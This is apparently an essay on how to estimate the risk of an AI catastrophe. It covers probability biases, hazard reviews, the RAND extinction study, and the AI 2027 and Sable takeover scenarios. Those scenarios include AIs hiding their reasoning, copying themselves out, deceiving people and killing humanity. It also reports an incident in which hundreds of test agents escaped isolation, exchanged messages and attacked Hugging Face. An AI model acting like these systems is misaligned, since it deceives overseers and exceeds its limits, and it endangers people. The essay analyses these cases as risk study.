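People also make the opposite mistake. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in the coming year that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The earthquake flood is one way the general flood could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the students' average estimate was 3.1 per cent for the earthquake flood and 2.2 per cent for a flood of any kind.

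The rule they broke is

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

and breaking it is known as the conjunction fallacy. Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, one group of them put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations at 0.47 per cent. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the outcome came to seem more than three times as likely.

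Critics, most famously the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, object that people in such experiments may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". They add that the error becomes much rarer when the question is about numbers of people rather than probabilities, as Tversky and Kahneman had also found. The objection is strong against their most famous example, in which 85 per cent of students thought that Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It is weaker against the flood and Poland questions, because participants gave numerical estimates. But those experiments compared separate groups, so no participant gave contradictory answers.

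Adding detail to a story about a route to disaster gives critics specific steps to question. It also makes the story less likely, since every extra step has to happen too, but readers tend to find the detailed version more convincing. A sceptic can fairly say this about any vivid account of an AI takeover. But the sceptic can't treat the low probability of one detailed story as the probability of a takeover. A takeover is at least as likely as any one story of it, and might happen in many other ways.

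Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). The students were more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning. Sherman and colleagues mention similar results for winning a contest and being arrested for a crime. Imagining can affect behavior as well as questionnaire answers, since homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

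Breaking an outcome into its routes has much the same effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. One group put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58 per cent. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent. The true figure was 92 per cent. For unnatural causes, a similar breakdown raised the total from 32 to 53 per cent, when the true figure was 8 per cent. Listing the routes separately raised the estimates both times, which made them more accurate only where people had started too low.

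Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence indicates, and this can happen to a whole society. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) publicly raised the possibility that newly created organisms might escape. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, scarier scenarios then got wider publicity and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The same could happen with AI, since people have spent years writing stories about how it might kill everyone.

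However, imagination can also improve people's perception of risk. A page by MCAB Lab, *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, describes research from 2021 that did this by pairing facts about the COVID-19 pandemic with imagined consequences. Participants in the other experiments made errors because they were given something to imagine but no new facts.

So the two errors don't cancel out. Someone who tries to picture an AI catastrophe and fails will tend to worry too little, and someone who has read a dozen detailed accounts of one will tend to worry too much, even if both have the same evidence about what AI systems can do.

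### What trained teams find

Intuition is a low standard for judging a serious search. Chemical companies have used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) since the 1960s. A team goes through a plant's design pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow, reverse flow, high pressure and so on. The list of questions makes the team consider failures that nobody would have thought of unprompted.

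Measuring how much such reviews find requires knowing what there was to find. Gregory Carter and Simon Smith (2006) came close to this with three British construction projects. They examined method statements, which are contractors' descriptions of how workers will do a job safely, and compared the hazards listed with those the contractors should have identified, given what the industry already knew. The highest share identified was 89.9 per cent on a nuclear industry project, 72.8 per cent on a railway project and 66.5 per cent on a project that combined railway and general construction work. At most 6.7 per cent of the method statements on any project identified every hazard.

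If we treat those percentages as detection probabilities, a failed search on the nuclear project would cut a 10 per cent prior to about 1 per cent, and one on the mixed project would cut it to about 3.6 per cent. Those reductions are useful, but Carter and Smith counted only hazards that the industry already understood, so their figures don't measure how well the same contractors would have spotted a new one.

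Another method is to ask two teams to list the ways the same process could fail, then compare the lists. Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber (2009) had two teams of staff at a British hospital trust separately analyse what could go wrong when the hospitals gave patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Fewer than one in five of the failures appeared on both lists.

We can turn this overlap into a rough estimate of d. If each team independently finds any given failure with probability d, then the share of all the listed failures that appear on both lists is

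d² / [1 − (1 − d)²] = d / (2 − d)

This equals one fifth when d is one third, so on these assumptions each team found less than a third of the failures there were to find. The true figure would be lower if the teams had blind spots in common, and higher if some of the failures they listed weren't real dangers. The number is strikingly low for hospital staff examining their own everyday work.

These two studies suggest that d for a competent review of a familiar activity can be anywhere from below a third to about nine tenths. It is hard to see why people would do better at reviewing a superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, than at reviewing a hospital ward.

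### Routes that experts missed

Slovic and colleagues list several ways in which experts overlook routes to disaster. One is to forget that a single event can disable several safeguards at once. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, and in 1975 one fire damaged all five because their control cables ran close together. Their other examples include the DC-10 airliner, whose designers didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems, and dams and levees, which made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, and the average yearly loss went up. Each case involved an interaction between two things that engineers had considered separately, which is what a review of one component at a time is most likely to miss.

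A better-known wrong prediction appeared in *Scientific American* in May 1940, five years before an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Under the headline "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", Jean Harrington told readers that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium would die out, and that people who had lost sleep over talk of atomic weapons could now rest.

The article made an understandable mistake when it applied a negative result from one arrangement of materials to all arrangements. Physicists had published experiments with ordinary uranium, often surrounded by water, and under those conditions the chain reaction does die out. But less than 1 per cent of ordinary uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, and ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team started a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942 by using graphite instead of water, and the Hiroshima bomb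 used uranium enriched in uranium-235.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a fairly small lump of pure uranium-235 would explode, and sent the British government a memorandum about it. The government kept the memorandum secret, so a journalist who later asked every physicist willing to talk would still have found no route to a bomb. A failed search of public sources is weaker evidence when the people who know most have reasons to keep quiet.

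People took much longer to recognize the danger of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed them in 1928 as refrigerants to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, as Midgley demonstrated in 1930 by inhaling some in front of an audience of chemists and using it to blow out a candle. For the next four decades manufacturers put CFCs into refrigerators and aerosol cans, and nobody described how these chemicals could harm the ozone layer.

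James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote with two colleagues in *Nature* in January 1973 that their presence constituted "no conceivable hazard". The following year, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described one in the same journal. CFCs are very stable, which made them safe to use in the home but also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Even Molina and Rowland didn't foresee the ozone hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

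The 1930 safety tests of CFCs were good tests for poison and fire. However careful, such tests would not have revealed the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer, and chemists at the time didn't know enough about ozone to look for it.

### Disasters that never came

False alarms are just as easy to find. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted that population would outgrow the food supply and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. There were terrible famines in that decade, but nothing on that scale, largely because farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. Ehrlich could picture the disaster much more clearly than how people would avert it, and this too was a failure of imagination, which made him too pessimistic.

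In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan and other scientists warned that the smoke might rise high enough to cool the climate and damage harvests in Asia. Every step in their scenario was specific and scientifically respectable, but one was false. Most of the smoke stayed low, and the air cleared within weeks of the last fire.

In a report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They concluded that only four were: the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists hadn't yet settled the question. The review gives little support to the view that regulators constantly protect the public from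 dangers that don't exist.

That is good evidence that people sometimes call alarms false too quickly, but it doesn't show that only 4 or 5 per cent of alarms are false. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if governments had acted to prevent a harm and evidence later showed that they needn't have. This excludes alarms that governments ignored and that came to nothing, so *The Population Bomb* wouldn't count unless some government had regulated because of it.

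### Why the two lists don't give a base rate

We can't reliably estimate d by counting cases like CFCs and the 1940 article against cases like Ehrlich and the Kuwaiti smoke, because the totals would depend mainly on who compiled the lists. We would need to know all the routes to disaster that existed at a given time and how many of them people had described beforehand. But we don't know about the routes that nobody has noticed yet, and the lists also omit the thousands of occasions on which engineers looked for a danger, found it and quietly designed it out.

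The rate of false alarms is similarly hard to measure, because we would need a record of every warning, including the many that everybody has forgotten. Some warnings also look false because people heeded them. Neither list could include human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it.

Medicine has done better, because regulators keep a complete list of the drugs they approve. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed up all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. By the time of the study, 71 of them (32 per cent) had been withdrawn, given a new warning of the most serious kind or named in a safety announcement. Manufacturers had withdrawn only three. So clinical trials often miss dangers worth warning doctors about, but rarely ones bad enough to take the drug off the market. No equivalent list exists for technologies that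 might destroy a civilisation, and it would probably be too short to give a useful percentage.

### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they can think of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that fitted their evidence equally well and were accepted by later scientists. He infers from this history that today's scientists are probably in the same position, at least when they theorise about things they can't observe directly. His argument counts against the no alternatives argument.

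Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that each part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same part in the child. On this theory, the parent's features help to cause the child's. Darwin didn't consider that both might come from a common source, hereditary material that passes down the generations and shapes each body in turn. His cousin Francis Galton proposed a similar idea, and Stanford argues that Darwin had trouble even understanding it. Darwin missed this possibility even though he was as able as any biologist of his time, had every motive to find the right answer and worked on the problem for years.

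The most obvious reply is that science has changed since Darwin's day. There are far more scientists now, most of the scientific work ever done is recent, and a large community should explore possibilities that a few gentleman scientists would miss. Stanford has answered that modern science may be more conservative in some ways, because researchers depend on grants and on the approval of their peers. If he is right, the extra researchers help less than we might expect, because teams with the same blind spot will miss the same possibilities.

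His argument about theories applies fairly well to routes to disaster. The best AI researchers could overlook a whole class of dangers, just as the best biologists of an age overlooked a whole class of explanations. But a low d doesn't justify predicting a catastrophe. The alternative Darwin failed to conceive of turned out to be genetics, which wasn't dangerous, and some of the things nobody has thought of about advanced AI may be reasons why a catastrophe won't happen, like the wheat Ehrlich didn't foresee.

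## What happened when people tried to describe a route from AI?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is perhaps the most careful published search for a route from AI to extinction. Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, began it with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

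### The RAND study

The researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. A catastrophe with survivors didn't count, even if it destroyed civilisation. They took three dangers that people often regard as threats to human existence (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out what an AI would have to do to cause extinction with each.

Nuclear weapons fitted the RAND team's hypothesis best. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer says that even launching all of them would most likely leave survivors. There are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and even if they set fire to the areas with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the full report at length, gives the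 verdict that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

The researchers found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 alive, the disease would have to spare just one person in about 1.7 million. The researchers thought that engineered pathogens could probably be lethal enough. The main obstacle they saw was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them. They couldn't rule out this route to extinction or determine whether it was likely.

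The surprising result concerned the climate. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable reports that the researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said AI's role in it was unclear.

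So the study narrowly failed to refute the hypothesis, partly because of how the hypothesis was worded. The researchers had found one physical process that would kill everyone and another that might, but neither was *conclusively* a threat from AI. Hardly any claim about a future technology could meet that standard. If they had started with the simpler hypothesis that nobody can describe a physically possible route, the study would have refuted it. Their finding also deserves more weight than it would from people who already expected a catastrophe, because sceptics are less likely to report a false route.

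They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it. Vermeer describes causing extinction as immensely challenging, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. "It is not absurd to say it could," he writes of AI killing us all. The summary of *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, describes human extinction in general as seemingly unlikely but impossible to rule out.

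The aim of causing extinction is an odd item on that list, since it isn't a capability and the researchers had set out to ignore motives. They included it because they concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. That is fair for nuclear weapons or a secret stockpile of gases, but RAND's three cases don't cover the side effects that mainly worry Yudkowsky and Soares, such as the waste heat that The Argument mentions.

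The researchers also worked mostly on one danger at a time, and their numbers are for each danger separately. They acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several, in which case a disease would not have to be so lethal, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to whatever came next.

### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on these dangers, objected the following month that RAND had studied the wrong task. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, because they only have to break resistance. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, although the German army had already been fighting its way through the country for four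 days. The group argues that an AI that had taken control in this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to.

This is a good objection, because most of RAND's obstacles matter only while humans can still fight back. An AI in control could spend centuries rather than months finding isolated communities. It would not have to hide its chemical plants from inspectors, and it could keep human maintainers alive until it had robots to replace them.

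One reader replied that the group should have given a concrete example, since even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. The reader also accused the group of changing the terms of the argument, because RAND had chosen to study techniques for killing everyone, and losing control of an AI doesn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The response was that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as past genocides show, and that an AI in control would be in no hurry.

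Both sides have a point. We can write the probability that matters to the Observatory as

P(extinction after a takeover) = P(AI takes control) × P(extinction, given that it has)

We can learn little about either factor from RAND's results. The objection makes extinction look much easier after a takeover, but the takeover is an added step that needs its own route. The group suggests that an AI might manipulate the media, or hack banks and hire people with the money. It admits that this is speculative and that no calculation could settle it. It also assumes that a takeover would probably be permanent, but human rulers lose control fairly often, and the group gives no reason why an AI wouldn't.

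### Conditions for any route

RAND derived its four requirements from three particular cases. In 2023, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, had looked for requirements that would apply much more widely. It assumed for the sake of argument that somebody would build a superintelligence, and asked how one species has driven another extinct. It found three ways: competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming the other species, and altering its environment. It argued that AI cannot yet do any of these to us.

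Humans supply AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks, so an AI that killed us would also destroy its own means of support. That would change only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centre construction were all automated. An AI can't hunt people unless someone gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build. The authors call these points "checkpoints", visible developments that would warn us the danger was becoming more realistic and give us a chance to intervene.

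This argument is much better than saying "I can't see how it would happen". If every route to extinction requires a fully automated economy, and we can see that ours is far from it, we don't have to imagine the routes one by one. The authors also say what would worry them, which many sceptics never do.

But their examples don't all support their case. To show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win, they mention that plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian period and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. This example also shows that a mass extinction doesn't require anybody to intend one, which makes it harder to apply RAND's conclusion about intention to every route.

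An AI's dependence on us also protects us only while it lasts. Richards and colleagues expect full automation to take a long time, partly because robotics develops more slowly than software, and they think each major step will give people an opportunity to stop. People might not take it, because companies already have good commercial reasons to automate mines and factories, without any AI tricking them into it. Richards and colleagues also consider whether a superintelligence might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose teaching people about AI and developing software against manipulation, much as we do against phishing emails. That seems optimistic, given that they have just assumed the superintelligence is better than us at almost every kind of thinking.

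### Two stories

Other people have tried to show how a catastrophe would unfold from start to finish. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, says that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", which is almost exactly the complaint Ng had made about the people who warned him. It also says that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and it was written to fill that gap.

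AI 2027 was written one period at a time, by asking what would happen next, until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the story begun again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a scenario, and on comments from more than 100 readers. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and the systems soon surpass its human researchers. In one ending, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, it races ahead for fear of losing to China, and nobody corrects its AI systems' misaligned goals. People let AI build a vast robot economy, and in 2030 an AI that sees humans as an obstacle kills them with biological weapons.

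The authors say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They describe their forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and think AI might overtake humans up to about five times faster or slower than in the story. All the steps from superhuman AI to extinction come after 2026. One of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. That is a reason to take his views on AI development seriously, but it doesn't show whether he can predict a takeover.

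Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a different story, in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. Sable learns to hide some of its reasoning, gets copies of itself out of the company and acquires money and human helpers. It could try to kill everyone with a disease at this point, but the power stations and data centres it needs to run would stop soon afterwards. Instead it releases a virus that seems mild and later causes cancer. People turn to AI for treatments and hand it more and more of the work that sick people can no longer do. When Sable no longer needs humans, it either kills them directly or expands its industry until the Earth is too hot for them.

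In both stories the AI waits until it can manage without us. The stories therefore share Richards and colleagues' view of what an AI would need, but differ from them on whether people would refuse to provide it. People in *AI 2027* provide it because they want to be richer and stronger than their rivals, while those in Sable's world do so because they are desperate.

In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story "isn't a prediction". In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say they chose the setup because it was plausible and easy to write, and they sketch other ways a story could begin. In one, AI progress stalls for about a decade before somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, there is no breakthrough, and AI gradually takes over more of the economy until, one ordinary day, it can push humans aside.

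The sceptical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) complains that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but instead offers vague theory, parables and a long piece of fiction. The criticism is fair if we treat the story as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in effect that their case rests on the arguments in Part I. But The Argument found those arguments much less convincing on whether anyone has to build a superintelligence with long-term goals than on what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the assumption that someone must, and a sceptic could accept every later step of Sable's story and still reject it.

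The story also depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Sable has several capabilities that today's most powerful models lack but could plausibly have within a few years, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes to a 40-minute video version. The video's makers changed some of these capabilities to keep the story closer to current AI, which shows in a small way how easily one can change the details of such a story and still reach the same ending.

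### Checking a single step

A detailed route at least gives experts something to check. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, examined the scenario's biological attack and found it "far from the slam-dunk" described there. He pointed out that technology in the story advances enormously in a few years. It is inconsistent to give the attacker all those advances and leave the defenders with today's technology.

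Buterin's defence requires people to have AI systems that are loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied, in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that in the story's catastrophic ending nobody works out how to make such systems. The disagreement began over biology but is therefore partly about misaligned goals. Buterin's objection is strong if many independent AI systems are working for us, but not if they share a flaw, as the systems in Ng's calculation might.

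The forum writer titotal, a physicist, examined a more exotic proposal in the 2023 post *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence might kill everyone with self-copying microscopic machines made of a diamond-like material. Titotal reviewed the research on building such material atom by atom and found that there had never been much experimental work and that most of it had stopped. Nobody was close to making anything like the machines Yudkowsky described.

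This is a serious problem for anyone who expects such machines soon. It doesn't show that they are impossible, since a field may stall for lack of money or good ideas, and a superintelligence might have better ideas. Yudkowsky had also offered them as a minimum, because he assumed a superintelligence would think of something better than he could. That protects his conclusion from titotal's criticism, but it also means the example gave the conclusion little support.

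### Too vague or too detailed

Critics say that descriptions of a route from AI to catastrophe give them nothing to assess when they lack details, and are too specific to be likely when they include them.

Press coverage in the autumn of 2026 mostly had the first problem. The day after Coxon's post, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked exactly how this would happen and answered that people might use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. A rogue AI could copy itself and resist shutdown, then develop biological or chemical weapons, cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack or concentrate power so much that civilisation fell. It might also help to build more powerful versions of itself before humans understood them. These categories of danger are too general to be routes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds much the same two pathways, weapons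 and loss of control, in academic work going back to 2014.

A short news article has little room for anything else, and there are good reasons not to publish detailed instructions for killing people. Like the physicists who kept quiet about uranium in 1940, the people who know most about a biological route may be the least willing to describe it. This makes it hard for critics to get the particulars they want, but it doesn't justify assuming that a convincing secret route exists.

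Axios also printed several estimates of the chance of "doom", including 99.99 per cent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton said anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", so the estimates can't make up for the missing details.

Detailed stories have the opposite problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Resources for Part II* that each decision in writing a scenario may look plausible by itself, but that after only a few of them any particular path has become very unlikely. Suppose a story contains ten turning points, and that at each one the story's version of events has an even chance of happening, given everything before it. The probability of the whole story is

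(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent

A critic would be right to call this story improbable, but a story with ten equally uncertain turning points in which engineers fix every fault and everybody lives happily is just as improbable. The ten turning points can go 1,024 ways, and the chance of catastrophe depends on how many of those ways end in one. If 51 do, the chance is about 5 per cent. If 1,000 do, it is about 98 per cent. Any single story is very unlikely in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by showing that this one is.

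The same sum works for routes that have nothing in common. If there are fifty routes, only one of which can happen, and each has a probability of 0.1 per cent, then the total is

50 × 0.1% = 5%

If they are independent instead, so that more than one could happen, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 per cent. Someone could examine all fifty, correctly find each very unlikely, and still be wrong to conclude there was little to worry about.

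However, this arithmetic only helps if there is some reason to believe the 0.1 per cent. If the right figure is 0.001 per cent, the total for all fifty routes is 0.05 per cent, and if none of them would work, it is zero. Inventors have designed many perpetual-motion machines, but the number of designs is no reason to think one will run, because the same laws of physics rule them all out. Fifty routes to an AI catastrophe could also all fail for a shared reason.

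A sceptic therefore does better to look for a condition that every route shares than to attack the routes separately. If no catastrophe can happen without some condition C, then

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(C)

however many routes there are. Say an AI can't cause extinction until it can run without human workers, and there is a 1 per cent chance of that by 2040. Then the probability that AI causes extinction by 2040 is at most 1 per cent, whether people have thought of fifty routes or five thousand. RAND's four requirements and the checkpoints of Richards and colleagues are the best candidates anyone has proposed for C, and they deserve more attention than another argument about whether Sable's virus is realistic.

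But one has to show that C is necessary for the catastrophe in question. An AI may well have to run without human workers to kill the last survivors, but it could wreck the power grids, ports and payment systems on which most people depend while it still relied on those workers. Its own data centres might fail as a result. So, as with Ng's estimate, a limit on the risk of extinction may not apply to the risk of collapse.

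## Why is harm to one person easier to picture than harm to a civilisation?

Many people who reject the idea of an AI catastrophe agree that AI can hurt and even kill people. Ng lists several harms he takes seriously. Richards and colleagues think AI could accidentally contribute to many deaths, potentially millions, for instance if a government built it into a system for launching nuclear weapons. They think a flawed and not very intelligent AI is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one, and they consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. The view that AI can harm people but not humanity may be correct, but some of its appeal may come from how much easier it is to describe harm to one person.

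### One death and its record

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her case and several similar ones. The court filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

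The allegation is that a boy talked to a chatbot, it encouraged him to kill himself, and he did. That involves one victim, one AI system and a very short chain of causes. Conversations with chatbots also tend to leave a written record. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes another case, in which the parents say their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life at about 2.10 a.m. on 30 March, 23 days before he died. Lawyers in such cases trace the causes of a death that has already happened, whereas anyone who describes a future catastrophe has to predict how it would come about.

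It may be hard to prove that a chatbot harmed someone, even when it is easy to say how it could have. Garcia settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes other families who are still finding out whether they can hold OpenAI legally responsible.

Explaining how an AI caused harm becomes more complicated with even two victims. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Their estates sued OpenAI separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed both cases to continue, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death may be a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's. Two deaths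 in one family may therefore need two causal accounts. Nobody could write eight billion of them, so an explanation of how a civilisational catastrophe could happen has to describe something that all the deaths have in common.

### Why separate harms don't add up to a catastrophe

Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of dying this year, and the risks are independent, so that one person's death makes nobody else's more or less likely. The chance that they all die is

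0.01^1,000 = 10^−2,000

which is a decimal point followed by 1,999 zeros and a 1. Even the chance that 50 or more of them die is less than one in a billion billion.

If a common cause (a single event or flaw that harms many people at once) also has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 1,000 people, the chance that everybody dies rises to almost exactly 0.1 per cent. Practically all of that risk comes from the common cause.

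But the independent risks kill more people on average, about ten a year compared with one for the common cause (0.1 per cent of 1,000). Someone who wanted to save as many of the 1,000 as possible this year would be right to start with the independent risks. She would go badly wrong only if she used them to judge whether everybody might die. She probably wouldn't learn of her mistake from experience, because a common cause with a 0.1 per cent chance of striking each year has about a 90 per cent chance of not striking in a century.

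The sceptic is right that more deaths linked to chatbots would not by themselves make extinction more likely. But the fact that these deaths are rare and scattered does not show that extinction is unlikely.

The example also assumes that the common cause always kills everyone. Suppose instead that each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of surviving it. About ten people would then survive on average, and the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. The overall chance that everyone dies falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23 million. RAND's point about isolated survivors is therefore a good argument against extinction, but a much weaker one against collapse, since a town that has lost 990 of its 1,000 people probably no longer has a working hospital or power station.

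Whether AI could cause a catastrophe therefore depends largely on whether it creates single causes that can each harm many people, and on how much of a society could survive one.

### Reach

To harm a civilisation, a common cause has to reach many people, and AI already does. Hundreds of millions of people talk to a handful of chatbots, and many companies build their products on the same few models.

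Wide reach alone doesn't make an AI system a threat to civilisation. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying because of it in a given year. About 500 people would die each year. Their deaths would cause a scandal and years of lawsuits, but hospitals, banks and governments would carry on as before.

Kinds of AI also differ in how much of society they can affect. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) expects that a superintelligence could affect nearly every part of society, while other AI systems typically affect particular areas, such as financial markets or the news. A chatbot that gives bad advice to half the world can't switch off a power station unless somebody has connected it to one.

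### Correlation

It matters more whether failures happen together. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, experts studied the parts of the financial system but missed what connected them. In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, brought together economists, regulators, civil servants and others to discuss her question. *The Global Financial Crisis* (Besley and Hennessy, 2009), a letter to the Queen, summarised their answers.

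Besley and Hennessy told the Queen that many people had foreseen a financial crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. The Bank of England had issued many warnings in its regular reports, and one large bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers. But most risk calculations covered only slices of the financial system, and no single authority had jurisdiction over the whole. People may have been right that the individual risks were small, but the risk to the system was vast. Besley and Hennessy blamed the disaster mainly on "a failure of the collective imagination".

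Some financiers claimed to have spread their risks so widely that they had almost eliminated them. Spreading risk works well when borrowers default for personal reasons, such as illness or divorce, because a bank with a small share of thousands of mortgages will lose a little on a few of them. It works much less well when house prices fall across a country, because many borrowers default together and every bank with a share of their mortgages loses money.

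In 2006, someone could have used the argument from failure of imagination to wrongly dismiss warnings of a financial crisis, since none of the people giving them could say exactly how it would unfold. But people often predict crashes, and Besley and Hennessy didn't count the false alarms.

A week later, the Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) called their diagnosis "tendentious" and instead blamed a profession that had become arrogant, narrow and closed-minded. If that was right, economists shared a blind spot, and adding more of them would not have helped much.

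AI adds another source of correlation, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents built on similar models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. If each had had an independent 1 per cent chance of joining, we would expect about 12 to have done so. The difference is probably because similar models tend to react to a situation in similar ways, and because these agents had found a way to exchange messages.

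The damage was far from civilisational. The agents broke into one company's systems, and people discovered and contained the attack. The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can fail together, but not whether they could do enough harm to bring down a society.

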